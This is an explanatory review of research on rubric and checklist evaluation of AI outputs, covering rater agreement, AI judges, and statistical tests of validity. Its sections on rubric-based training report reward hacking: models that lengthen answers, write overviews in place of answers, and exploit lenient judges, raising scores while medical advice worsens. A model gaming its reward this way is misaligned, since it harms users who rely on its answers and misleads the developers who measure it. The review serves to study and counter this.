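Translators agreed most when they marked errors while comparing two translations side by side. For English to German, seeing two translations together raised agreement only if the translators also marked errors. For Chinese to English, agreement was similar with all three methods. All the agreement scores (alphas) were low, partly because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

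Seeing translations side by side also made the error marking more consistent. When the same error appeared in two Chinese-to-English translations, annotators marked it in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. Penalising one system but not another for the same mistake adds random error to the comparison, and viewing the outputs together removes some of it.

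This suggests that a developer can combine decomposition with comparison, and that the rubrics may have done poorly with the lawyers partly because each output was scored separately. But Song, Riley and colleagues had no independent measure of which translation was better. The side-by-side annotators agreed more, but they may still have missed the same errors.

### Is the feature present, or is the rule broken?

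Another experiment, in *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), kept the absolute format and changed only whether people judged the parts or the whole. It used four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule banned three features, such as aggressive dogs in the pet policy. People judged photographs and online comments rather than AI outputs, but the task is much like checking a chatbot's reply against a safety policy.

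For each rule, the researchers collected judgments of 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people, who didn't know there was a rule, said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any of them. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then selected features to explain their answer. Logically, the two methods should give the same answer.

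The group that judged features produced more violation verdicts than the other group under all four rules. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. In these figures, differences in opposite directions cancel out. The average absolute difference was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 points for meals and pets. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of the photographs judged under the meal policy.

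Part of the gap could come from how the researchers combined the answers. If someone wrongly ticks each feature 5% of the time, independently, then 14% of harmless photographs will have at least one tick and count as violations. But the people who knew the rule also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. This comparison may be biased too, because someone who has just said that a dog is allowed has a reason not to tick "aggressive". The researchers tested on a smaller sample whether giving the verdict before or after judging the features changed the answers, and found no significant difference.

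Missing context doesn't explain the gap either. People who judged the features after learning, for instance, that the clothes were for an office or school still gave significantly different answers from people who applied the rule. In MIT's *Study*, a news article about the work, Balagopalan suggests that people may be more lenient when they judge whether someone has broken a rule, although the experiment didn't test this. A wrong finding of guilt could harm someone in a way that a wrong answer about a photograph wouldn't.

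Balagopalan and colleagues argue that if a system is meant to reproduce human judgments about rules, the direct verdict is the right standard. By that standard, the feature-based labels were too harsh, and so were the image and text classifiers trained on them. It is less clear that this standard suits AI safety, where leniency towards a chatbot doesn't spare an accused person, and missing a lethal dose is worse than flagging a safe answer. The experiment shows that a feature list and a direct question can produce different violation rates even when they express the same rule, but not which rate is right. A company that switches from one to the other could therefore mistake the change in method for a change in its model's behaviour.

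### AI judges with and without checklists

The next experiments used AI models as judges and compared their judgments with human ratings as the standard. The results show when checklists make models agree more with people, but they may not apply to human raters, who tire, skim and remember earlier answers.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, asked whether a model needs a checklist every time it judges an answer. They had each model evaluate the same answer or pair of answers ten times without a checklist. They gave it one only if its verdicts varied too much, and otherwise kept the original verdict. They tested 48 combinations of eight models and six ways of writing checklists. This selective approach significantly improved accuracy in 20 of the 48 when the task was to choose between two answers, but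 made no significant difference in any of them when the task was to score one answer from 1 to 5.

The two tasks used different data, so the format may not explain the difference in results. The data for choices had 885 pairs, and annotators agreed on the labels over 90% of the time. The data for scoring had only 250 answers, and the reported correlations for its human ratings were 0.353 on easy tasks and 0.519 on hard ones, so small improvements would have been harder to detect. Always using a checklist also seems reasonable for choices, since six of the eight models did worst without one.

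The researchers then removed checklist items one at a time to measure each item's effect. In the checklists that had made a model's scores less like people's, about 40% of the items reduced that agreement, mostly by a little. The researchers read a sample of these items and judged over 85% of them to be sound, and most of the sound ones overlapped with items that people had written for the same tasks. An item can therefore be sensible and still pull a score away from the human average. The researchers suspect that the human ratings were inconsistent, but people may also have cared about the item and given it much less weight than the checklist did. A developer who deleted every such item would be fitting the checklist to the ratings, including their faults.

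In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from decomposition. They had GPT-4o and a Llama model rate student essays and answers to detailed instructions. The figures below are Kendall's tau for the instruction task. This rank correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

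| How the AI judge rated | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Yes-or-no items, one request per item | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Yes-or-no items, all in one request | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The researchers compared the models' overall scores with people's overall scores, and the models' item scores with people's item scores, so the table shows how well a model reproduced each kind of human rating, not which kind was more valid. The clearest result is the drop in the last row. When the models answered all the items together, they leaned heavily towards "yes", much as a human rater might let a good first impression affect every item. Asking about each item separately, with the same wording, removed most of the problem.

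Huynh and colleagues suggest that scoring qualities separately helps more when the overall question is complicated. GPT-4o's overall scores agreed least with people's on the essay topic with the most complex instructions, and on that topic its scores for four of the five separate qualities agreed more closely. On two topics with simpler instructions, overall scoring mostly did better. Llama's results don't fit this explanation. On the complex topic, its overall scores matched people's more closely than any of the scores it gave when rating the separate qualities together. Three topics are also too few to establish whether the explanation is right.

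In this study, the same three experts gave each answer in the instruction task both an overall score and a set of yes-or-no marks. The rankings from the two methods differed noticeably, with a tau of 0.53. Some of that difference is random error, and some may reflect aspects of quality that the overall scores captured but the checklist items missed. Counting every "yes" equally could also have contributed.

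### How the items are combined

Changing the weights of the items usually makes little difference, as in Dawes's experiments. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the rubric items fixed and had two AI judges combine the scores in four ways, varying the weights and whether the items were grouped under broader headings. Depending on the method, one judge picked the better answer 72.2% to 73.2% of the time, and the other 71.3% to 73.3%.

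Deductions can matter much more. GPT-5.4 also graded the legal outputs with the lawyers' rubrics. It gave better outputs more points but deducted more from them too.

| Quality level | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent outputs had the lowest total. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent above intermediate in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. The excellent outputs probably lost more points partly because longer answers contain more statements for a grader to object to. This is consistent with the finding that weights hardly matter, because Dawes's formulas worked when every item was scored in the right direction, whereas here the deductions rose with the intended quality. But the errors may have been real, in which case the deductions were right and the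 intended order was wrong. Removing the deductions changed little for the human lawyers.

Developers can also choose weights for the wrong reason. In MQM, a translation usually loses 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems. Neither is evidence that a major error is five times as bad for a reader. They also dropped a more severe category, "critical", partly because they expected annotators to disagree about what belonged in it. That probably helped reliability, but a translated leaflet with a hundredfold error in the dose then loses 5 points, the same as one with five awkward phrases. This is reasonable for ranking translation systems on news articles but would be dangerous for checking medical leaflets.

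A stricter rule counts one output as better only if it is at least as good on every item and better on at least one. Huynh and colleagues used this rule, known as Pareto dominance, to compare essays because they didn't know how much each quality should count. It avoids arbitrary weights, but it often can't rank two outputs. If one paracetamol reply gives the right dose but no advice about rest, and another gives a lethal dose but good advice about rest, neither dominates the other.

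Rejecting any output that fails a safety item solves that problem, but it also rejects more safe outputs as the list grows. If raters wrongly fail a safe output on each item 5% of the time, independently, a ten-item list rejects about 40% of safe outputs. A developer could apply the rule only to the few errors that nothing else in the answer can make up for, such as a lethal dose, and have a second rater confirm each failure before rejecting the output.

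## What happens when models are trained on checklist scores

Most of the answers in the comparisons so far came from models that had never trained on the checklist. Training is a harder test because the model keeps changing its answers to raise its score. Among ordinary answers about paracetamol, one that warns about alcohol is probably also careful about the dose, so an item about alcohol helps measure quality in general. If training rewards that item, the model can learn to add a sentence about alcohol to every answer, and the item then no longer separates good answers from bad ones. A checklist can therefore be valid for ordinary answers and lose that validity during training. Anything the items leave out can also get worse, since a decline there doesn't lower the score.

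### How a rubric becomes a reward

In the usual procedure, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16. A judge, almost always another AI model, marks each answer against the prompt's rubric, and a formula turns the marks into a reward. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the formula that allows for penalties:

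reward = (weight of desirable items met + weight of undesirable items avoided) ÷ total weight of all items

Suppose the four paracetamol items have weights that add up to 10, and the model writes two answers.

| Item (weight) | Short answer, correct dose | Longer answer, hundredfold overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Other medicines (4) | Yes | Yes |
| Alcohol (3) | Yes | Yes |
| Warning symptoms (2) | No | Yes |
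| Self-care (1) | No | Yes |
| Reward | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The longer answer scores higher, so training pushes the model towards it. Its two extra facts are true and useful, but it loses no points for the overdose because no checklist item covers it.

Adding a penalty for an excessive dose solves the problem only if the penalty is large enough. With a weight of 2, the safe answer scores 0.75 and the dangerous one 0.83. The safe answer scores higher only if the weight exceeds 3, the combined value of the two extra facts, and each further fact that only the dangerous answer includes raises that threshold. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model increases its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

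### Gains from training on checklists

Early experiments found clear benefits. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated checklists for 130,000 user requests. To make each checklist, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a larger model listed the ways an answer could fail. The larger model then scored pairs of new answers on every item, with help from short programs for items that code could check exactly. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

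They also trained the same model on several other signals, including overall scores from the same judge without a checklist and scores from Skywork, a leading reward model. The first three benchmarks below test how well a model follows explicit instructions. The last two measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Same judge, overall score | Skywork |
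|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 |

Checklist training was the only method that improved all five results, and it did better on every benchmark than training on the same judge's overall scores. It beat training with the Skywork reward model only on instruction following, which is close to what the checklists measured. Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval.

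A signal that rates answers well is not necessarily the best one to train on. On RewardBench, which tests whether scores pick out the answer that annotators preferred, the checklist scores were less accurate than Skywork's. The gap was widest on safety, where the checklist scores were 71.4% accurate and Skywork's were 93.0% accurate. Viswanathan and colleagues say that their method is no substitute for safety training.

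The researchers also ran into reward hacking early on. Some models learned to write a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a maximum-weight item to every checklist to check whether the answer addressed the request directly, avoided excessive or off-topic material, and had a suitable tone. That item is broad enough to bring back some overall judgment.

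In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model on medical and scientific questions. Their best method beat training on a judge's direct 1-to-10 ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, not percentage points.

Many of their rubrics came from reference answers, so either the rubrics themselves or the extra information in those answers may have helped. One of their experiments gives HealthBench scores with and without each, in all four combinations.

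| How the judge rated answers in training | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Overall score, guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom right cell, the model that wrote the rubric was given the reference answer. Rubrics added about 8 points without reference answers and about 4 points with them, so both helped. Rubrics written by physicians reached 34.8%, about the same as AI-written rubrics based on reference answers.

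The judge in the bottom row read all the items and gave one overall score, which worked better than adding up the item scores with a formula. The judge seems to have used the items as a guide to what to look for and weighted each one according to the particular answer.

HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so it may miss the same flaws as the training rubrics, a form of criterion contamination. The multiple-choice test avoids that problem, but the gain on it was smaller. Gunjal and colleagues also found that removing the items about common mistakes left the score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that models are bad at writing such items because it requires anticipating how an answer will go wrong.

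### A lenient judge or an incomplete rubric

A model can get undeserved reward in two ways. The judge may credit an item that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important even if the judge applies every item correctly. To separate these, Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on the same rubrics with either a weaker judge (GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the answers.

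To measure judge error, the researchers counted how often all three panel judges rejected the credit on items that the model had just started to earn credit for. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Three kinds of mistake were roughly equally common: crediting an item when the answer met only part of it, crediting a claim the answer only implied, and accepting a related point in place of the required one.

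The panel may have been wrong to reject some of the credit, since its members matched human experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did on other answers the experts had marked. But the medical model trained with the weaker judge also did worse on HealthBench. Its score peaked at 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%, while the model trained with the stronger judge reached 31.6%.

Training with a stronger judge did not fix the rubrics' flaws. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the trained model's answers differed.

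| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Items that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and items about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion items that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance items fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers that satisfied more inclusion items also contained more false claims, mainly because they made more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were false was unrelated to how many inclusion items an answer satisfied. These are correlations, and the researchers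 did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would have prevented the decline.

The comparison without the rubric was also not fully holistic, because the panel had to score five qualities before giving an overall score. The panel also had to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That rule is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the trained model's main fault and probably lowered its overall score. The result also varied between subjects. In science, the model trained with the stronger judge still won 37.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model. Each result comes from a single training run.

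On HealthBench questions, the trained model's score under the physicians' rubrics rose from 21.2% to 30.8%, while the panel's overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. A large HealthBench gain like the one Gunjal and colleagues reported can therefore come with answers that are slightly worse overall. The rating fell less than on the other medical prompts, but the model had not trained on the physicians' rubrics, so the smaller decline doesn't show that training on them would be safer.

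### Better coverage, worse medical advice

The clinical study *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found a much larger decline. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then scored its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the score on HealthBench's detailed items for each conversation. Appropriateness was the score on a separate set of items that physicians had agreed on, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right for this user. Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

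The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both the physicians' items for that case, one of which required that advice to seek care not be buried in a long text. In another case, the model wrote more than 2,000 characters before telling the user to call 911.

This result shows that training on one set of checklist items can damage what another set measures. Because both measures are checklists, it does not compare a checklist with overall judgment. On medicine, though, judges that compared the answers without a rubric also agreed that the untrained model was better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%.

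The researchers also found signs of the problem before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Both changes were within the roughly one-point change that a harmless paraphrase produced. A model could therefore leave out the key advice, mention one more medical term and still receive a higher reward.

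Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing, where both judges almost always preferred the trained model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain the improvement in writing.

### Changing how the items combine

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up the item scores, which lets easy points offset a serious failure. The paracetamol example has both problems. The first rubric had no item for the dose, and the second had one with too little weight.

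To test the second explanation, the researchers kept the medical items but scored them in groups. One method gave credit only when an answer met every item in a group. Another, called ProRubric, rewrote each group as a single requirement with a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that canceled all credit for the group.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
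| Sum of the items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of the items, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups in which every item must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads all the items | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Changing the weights didn't help either. Grouping the items without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that summing the items was part of the problem. In science, though, the same change recovered little.

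A single overall score from a judge that read the checklist items did as well as ProRubric, and it needs no grouping or failure clauses. This method also did best in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. ProRubric still adds up the group scores, so a model can gain by writing more. Even with the best reward in the table, the model ended 17 points below where it started.

Another result suggests that the reward itself may be unsuitable for some medical tasks. When the researchers trained the model to imitate ready-made answers supplied with the same rubric data, appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model, and the HealthBench score rose by 9 points. However, the GPQA-Diamond score fell by about 5 points.

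### Dropping items at random

A model can exploit a rubric more easily when the same items earn points at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of the items at each step. They scored every answer to a given prompt on the same remaining items so that the scores stayed comparable. They tracked progress with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge that was never used in training.

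Without dropout, both judges' scores rose at first. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

Dropping half the items raised the stronger judge's average score late in training, compared with training without dropout, from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropout slowed the decline in scores but did not stop it. In science, the model trained without dropout had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping training at the peak would have helped more than dropout did. A developer would need a better judge than the one used in training to recognise that peak.

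Giving more weight to the checklist items that best distinguished between answers produced worse results, with an average of 27.0% in medicine. Yang, Guo and colleagues suspect that this weighting concentrates training on the items the model is learning to exploit.

Dropout can't add an item that a rubric lacks. Both judges also used the same rubrics, so the experiment mainly measures how far the model exploited the training judge's errors. It would not have detected a fault that no rubric item covered.

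### Recovering what the rubric leaves out

An overall preference may contain some of the missing information. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) combined a rubric with a reward model trained on overall preferences. They sorted the rubric's items into broad qualities, such as factual reliability and communication style. They put the scores for each quality on a common scale and weighted the qualities equally, so that a quality with many items could not dominate. They then added the part of the reward model's score that the rubric scores could not predict. In the lens model, this part is the remainder, which can hold the lost holistic signal.

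The results below are average scores late in training on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark. The untrained model scored 61.75.

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Rubric, items added up | 67.41 |
| Rubric, qualities balanced | 72.46 |
| Overall preference only | 77.08 |
| Rubric plus overall preference | 78.12 |
| Balanced rubric plus the unpredicted part of the preference | 79.58 |

Balancing the qualities helped and kept answers shorter. But the overall preference alone beat the rubric by almost 10 points, and the best combination added only 2.5 more. Arena-Hard measures which answer a judge prefers overall, so it favours a reward that predicts preferences. Xia and colleagues tested the combined reward only on chat because suitable preference models for science and medicine were not readily available. Those are also the subjects where rubrics did the most harm in the clinical study.

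### Overall preferences can fail in training too

Most of the evidence that rubric training makes answers worse comes from AI judges, which have their own biases. In the clinical study's science comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%, so at least one of them was badly wrong. People might also have minded the extra length less than the panel did. The lawyers in JudgmentBench, for example, tended to choose longer answers.

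If raters like long answers, a model trained on their overall verdicts will probably learn to write them, even if the extra text isn't useful. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models trained on preferences tend to rely on length and formatting. Yang, Guo and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall with rubrics, and they credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton with finding the same pattern earlier with learned reward models.

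The studies that found a decline mainly compared rubric-trained models with untrained ones, so they don't show that training on overall verdicts would have been better. When researchers compared training on rubrics with training on overall verdicts, the result seems to have depended on where the verdicts came from. Rubrics did better than an AI judge that gave each answer an overall score, while reward models trained on large sets of preferences matched or beat rubrics on general chat. None of these experiments had the same experts score answers both ways and then trained one model on each set of scores.

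## Tests that separate better measurement from mere agreement

Experiments on AI outputs have often changed several things at once or lacked a sound standard. An AI developer could avoid both problems with one study of its own outputs and use the results to decide whether to keep a checklist.

### Four groups of raters

The developer assigns each rater at random to one of four groups, or arms, which all judge the same outputs.

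| | One output at a time | Two outputs side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | One score | Choose the better output |
| Decomposed | Score each item | Choose the better output on each item |

A formula fixed in advance combines the item judgments. Comparing the rows shows the effect of splitting the judgment, and comparing the columns shows the effect of viewing outputs side by side. In the legal study by Yang, Chen and colleagues, lawyers worked only in the top right and bottom left cells, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

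Whether a judge scores answers separately or compares them can matter a great deal by itself. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge the overall quality of answers in 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, using two methods without a checklist. When the model scored each answer separately, 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it chose between the two answers, only 3.9% tied, and its choices achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement over picking at random, compared with 21.1% for separate scoring. If the separate scores had come from a checklist, readers might have blamed the checklist for the ties.

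Each rater should stay in one arm, because ticking ten items influences the overall score a rater gives afterward. Overall impressions can also influence item ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators rated some outputs that the researchers had taken from a different prompt. Those outputs were irrelevant but no less fluent or factual, yet annotators seemed unable to separate those qualities from their overall impression. Including a few mismatched outputs in the decomposed arms would show how well raters judge the items separately.

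All four arms should get the same reference material, such as a table of dose ranges. Each output needs at least three raters per arm so that the developer can measure agreement and test averaged ratings. Each arm also needs dozens of raters, or the results may depend on which raters were assigned to it.

Cunnington, Neville and Norman made a simpler comparison in a clinical examination. Examiners scored 39 medical students with checklists and another 57 with one overall rating per station, and both sets of scores were compared with results from a multiple-choice test. The two methods were equally reliable, and their correlations with the test were similar. But the two groups contained different students, which could have hidden a difference between the methods.

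Results from other tasks are a poor substitute for such a study. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) used matched prompts to compare AI judges that split an answer into parts with judges that applied one overall rubric. Judges using the overall rubric were 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate on one dataset and 2 to 7 points more accurate on another, but elsewhere the judges that split answers did at least as well.

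### Choosing the standard

The developer should choose the standard before seeing any ratings, to avoid being tempted to pick one that favours the checklist. Each of the four main candidates has a serious weakness.

With planted errors, everyone knows which output is worse. But they test only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant, and people who write a checklist will tend to plant mistakes that its items cover. Zhu (2026), *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short science answers, each containing a random selection from ten facts, and used a checklist that asked about the same ten facts. This is a good way to measure how accurately a judge applies the items, but it cannot reveal that an item is missing.

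Verified answers, such as programs that pass a set of tests, don't depend on opinion, but the tests can be wrong. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, cite an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from a well-known programming benchmark. The audit found material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests rejected valid programs for lacking a detail that the task description never mentioned. The auditors had selected tasks that one model did not consistently solve, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

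Later outcomes are closest to what people care about, but they take time and have many causes. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief can lose because of unfavorable facts or the judge's preferences. Outcomes also exist only for outputs that somebody used, so a developer will have none for the dangerous answers it withheld.

The remaining option is extended review, in which experts who never see the checklist spend perhaps 15 minutes on each output, checking its claims, listing its errors and then scoring it. They can catch faults nobody anticipated. But they are expensive, they disagree, and they may share biases with the raters, such as a preference for long answers. Because they also finish with an overall verdict, using their reviews as the standard may favour the study arms that use overall ratings.

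Experts can save time by reviewing only the pairs that two methods rank differently. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), four annotators did this without knowing which method had ranked which text higher. Excluding ties, they agreed with an AI model's scores rather than scores derived from earlier human annotations in all but one case. This shows which method is better where the two differ, but it can't reveal errors they share.

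Another way to save on human labeling is to have people label a small random sample and use those labels to correct an AI judge's scores for the rest. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that this detected real differences better than the human labels alone.

For most developers, the best choice is probably extended review of ordinary outputs plus a separate set of planted dangerous errors, chosen by people who did not help write the checklist.

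### An invented study

Suppose a developer wants to test a ten-item checklist for chatbot answers about medicines. The study has 300 questions with four answers each. Two clinicians review every answer without seeing the checklist. Their reviews take 600 hours in total, and the average of their scores has a reliability of 0.80. Another 60 answers contain planted dangerous errors.

Each question has four answers, which form six pairs, for a total of 1,800 pairs. The table shows how often each arm favoured the answer the clinicians had scored higher, with ties counted as half.

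| | One answer at a time | Two answers side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65% | 69% |
| Decomposed | 73% | 75% |

Splitting the judgment adds 8 points when raters see one answer at a time and 6 points when they see two. A developer who compared only the separately scored checklist with overall choices would have found a gain of 4 points and underestimated the effect of splitting.

This developer needs to know whether a single answer is good enough to show a user, so the remaining calculations use the two arms that score answers one at a time. They also use ratings from another group of raters, who applied a second team's rival checklist to the same answers.

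| One rater per answer | Overall score | Checklist | Rival checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Correlation with clinicians | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Correlation predicted from reliability alone | – | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| True-score correlation | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Dangerous answers missed, out of 60 | 18 | 24 | 9 |

### Does the checklist measure something closer to quality?

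To find out, the developer corrects each correlation for random error with the attenuation formula, which gives the true-score correlations:

- overall score: 0.45 ÷ √(0.40 × 0.80) = 0.80
- checklist: 0.67 ÷ √(0.70 × 0.80) = 0.90

If the checklist had only made raters more consistent, the correlation between their ratings and the clinicians' would have been 0.45 × √(0.70 ÷ 0.40), or 0.60. The actual correlation was 0.67, so the ratings also moved closer to what the clinicians measure. With 1,200 answers, the gap between 0.80 and 0.90 is fairly clear, but with 300 it could be due to chance.

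All these correlations should be calculated within questions, by subtracting the average score for each question. Some questions get good answers from every model, and a judge can score those answers highly without being able to tell which answer to a given question is best. In Landesberg's main data, the judge's correlation with the standard was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 within questions.

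The correction also needs the right measure of reliability, which is how well raters agree. Software often reports internal consistency, which is how well a checklist's items agree with one another, and the two are easy to confuse. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 answers against ten items each and calculated an internal consistency of 0.5223, compared with 0.5231 for marks with no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, internal consistency ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Agreement between raters also rises when outputs differ more, which is another reason to give every arm the same outputs.

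Researchers can even choose the wrong agreement statistic. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, notes that Cohen's kappa, a common choice, assumes that the same two raters judge everything, whereas most AI evaluations rotate their raters. Krippendorff's alpha allows for rotation. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban proposes requiring an alpha of at least 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is released, but warns that raters can agree on a distorted signal.

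When a correlation is corrected for unreliability, the reliability figure should describe the same unit as the correlation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlates scores for whole models, so it uses the reliability of model averages (0.31 to 0.62). Using the lower reliability of single-response ratings (0.18 to 0.43) would have made the corrected correlations too large. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that corrected values can even exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation.

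The correction is least trustworthy when reliability is very low. The occupation ratings in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* were so unreliable that even a perfect measure could correlate with them at only about 0.30, and the margin of error puts that limit anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.40. A developer with ratings this unreliable should collect more of them before correcting anything.

### Would more raters do as well?

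A checklist takes longer to use than an overall score, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same amount of rater time. If an overall score takes two minutes and a checklist takes six, the fair comparison is between one checklist rating and the average of three overall scores.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three overall scores a reliability of 3 × 0.40 ÷ 1.80, or 0.667. This average should correlate with the clinicians' scores at 0.80 × √(0.667 × 0.80), or 0.58, which is below the checklist's 0.67. Writing the checklist also took 40 hours, enough time to collect one more overall score per answer, but averaging four scores would raise the expected correlation only to 0.61. The developer would need about 12 overall scores per answer, or 24 minutes of rating, to match a single checklist rater.

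The developer should also average the actual ratings and check that the result matches the formula. Averaging works well only if raters' errors are largely independent. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) points out that nobody had tested this for AI models marking real student writing. If the average of three overall scores had reached 0.67 here, the checklist's only advantage would have been convenience.

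### Does an overall score add anything?

To check whether a checklist misses information that an overall score captures, researchers usually run a regression that predicts the standard from both scores. If the overall score still improves the prediction after controlling for the checklist score, they conclude that the checklist missed something.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show why this conclusion is often wrong in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. On hot days people buy more ice cream, and more people die in swimming pools. Controlling for the temperature removes the link. But if the analyst has only people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40, those ratings capture only part of the effect of temperature, and ice cream sales account for some of the rest. In 10,000 simulations, ice cream sales appeared to predict the deaths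 92% of the time, even after controlling for felt heat.

If a checklist score measures the right thing but does so unreliably, an overall score that measures the same thing will seem to add something new. A larger sample makes this mistake more likely because it more reliably detects the effect that remains after accounting for the noisy checklist score. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with 30,000 cases, modest correlations and a reliability of 0.40, the false positive rate was 76% instead of the intended 5%.

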